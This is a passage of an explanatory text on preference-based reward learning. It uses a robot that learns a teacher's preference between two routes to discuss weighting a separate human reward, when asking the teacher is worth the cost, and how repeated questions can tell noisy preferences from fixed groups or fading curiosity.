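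If the robot is hers and she enjoys watching its journeys, there is a good case for keeping her curiosity. Removing it would replace what she wants with what the designers think she ought to want. Designers could keep it with the method in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds a weighted human reward to the task reward and learns the human reward from people's reasons as well as their preferences. The two rewards stay separate, so designers can change the weight later without starting again. If her curiosity about B is worth 5.4, for example, the robot takes B only when the weight is above 0.74. To set the weight, designers would need to know how much task reward she would give up and whether she is still pleased with the choice after several weeks.

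Asking the teacher is best when the data don't show whether her choices reflect the task or her own aims and the difference matters, as with a teacher who avoids gambles. But questions take up her time, she may not know her own motives, and she may have a reason to exaggerate if other teachers disagree with her.

The earlier odds give a rough idea of when a question is worth asking. At even odds the robot takes A, and it loses 1.39 per trip if she values B. The expected loss over 1,000 trips is about 700, which easily justifies a question. After three refusals, the expected loss is only about 20.

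In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider three responses to disagreement: averaging it out as noise, personalising the system, or asking for more information. They say most preference datasets cannot show which response is right, and they prove this for anonymous choices between two options. If 60% of answers favour A over B, each person might have a 60% chance of picking A. There might instead be two fixed camps, or as many as 80% of the answers could come from people with no preference who had to pick something.

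Asking some people the same question twice and offering a "no preference" button would distinguish these cases, and both are easy to add. With a 60–40 split, two different people disagree 48% of the time. If people disagree with themselves just as often when asked again, the split is noise, and if they never do, there are fixed camps. In simulations, a rule that used both kinds of data reliably chose the right response, while a rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance. Saravanan and colleagues have not tested this on people, who might remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

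Asking the same question twice, once while B is new and again when it is familiar, could also reveal fading curiosity. A teacher whose chance of picking B falls from 80% to 20% will contradict herself 68% of the time. If all the teachers are like her and half the answers come from each period, two answers from different people will disagree only 50% of the time. Neither random mistakes nor fixed differences between groups of teachers can make people disagree with themselves more often than with each other.

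A teacher who consistently chooses route B out of curiosity would look like a member of a fixed group, and so would one who believes B is the better route. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, a lasting difference between people may reflect their values or something irrelevant, such as how they read the instructions. The designers would have to ask the teacher why she prefers B and whether she wants the robot to prefer it too.
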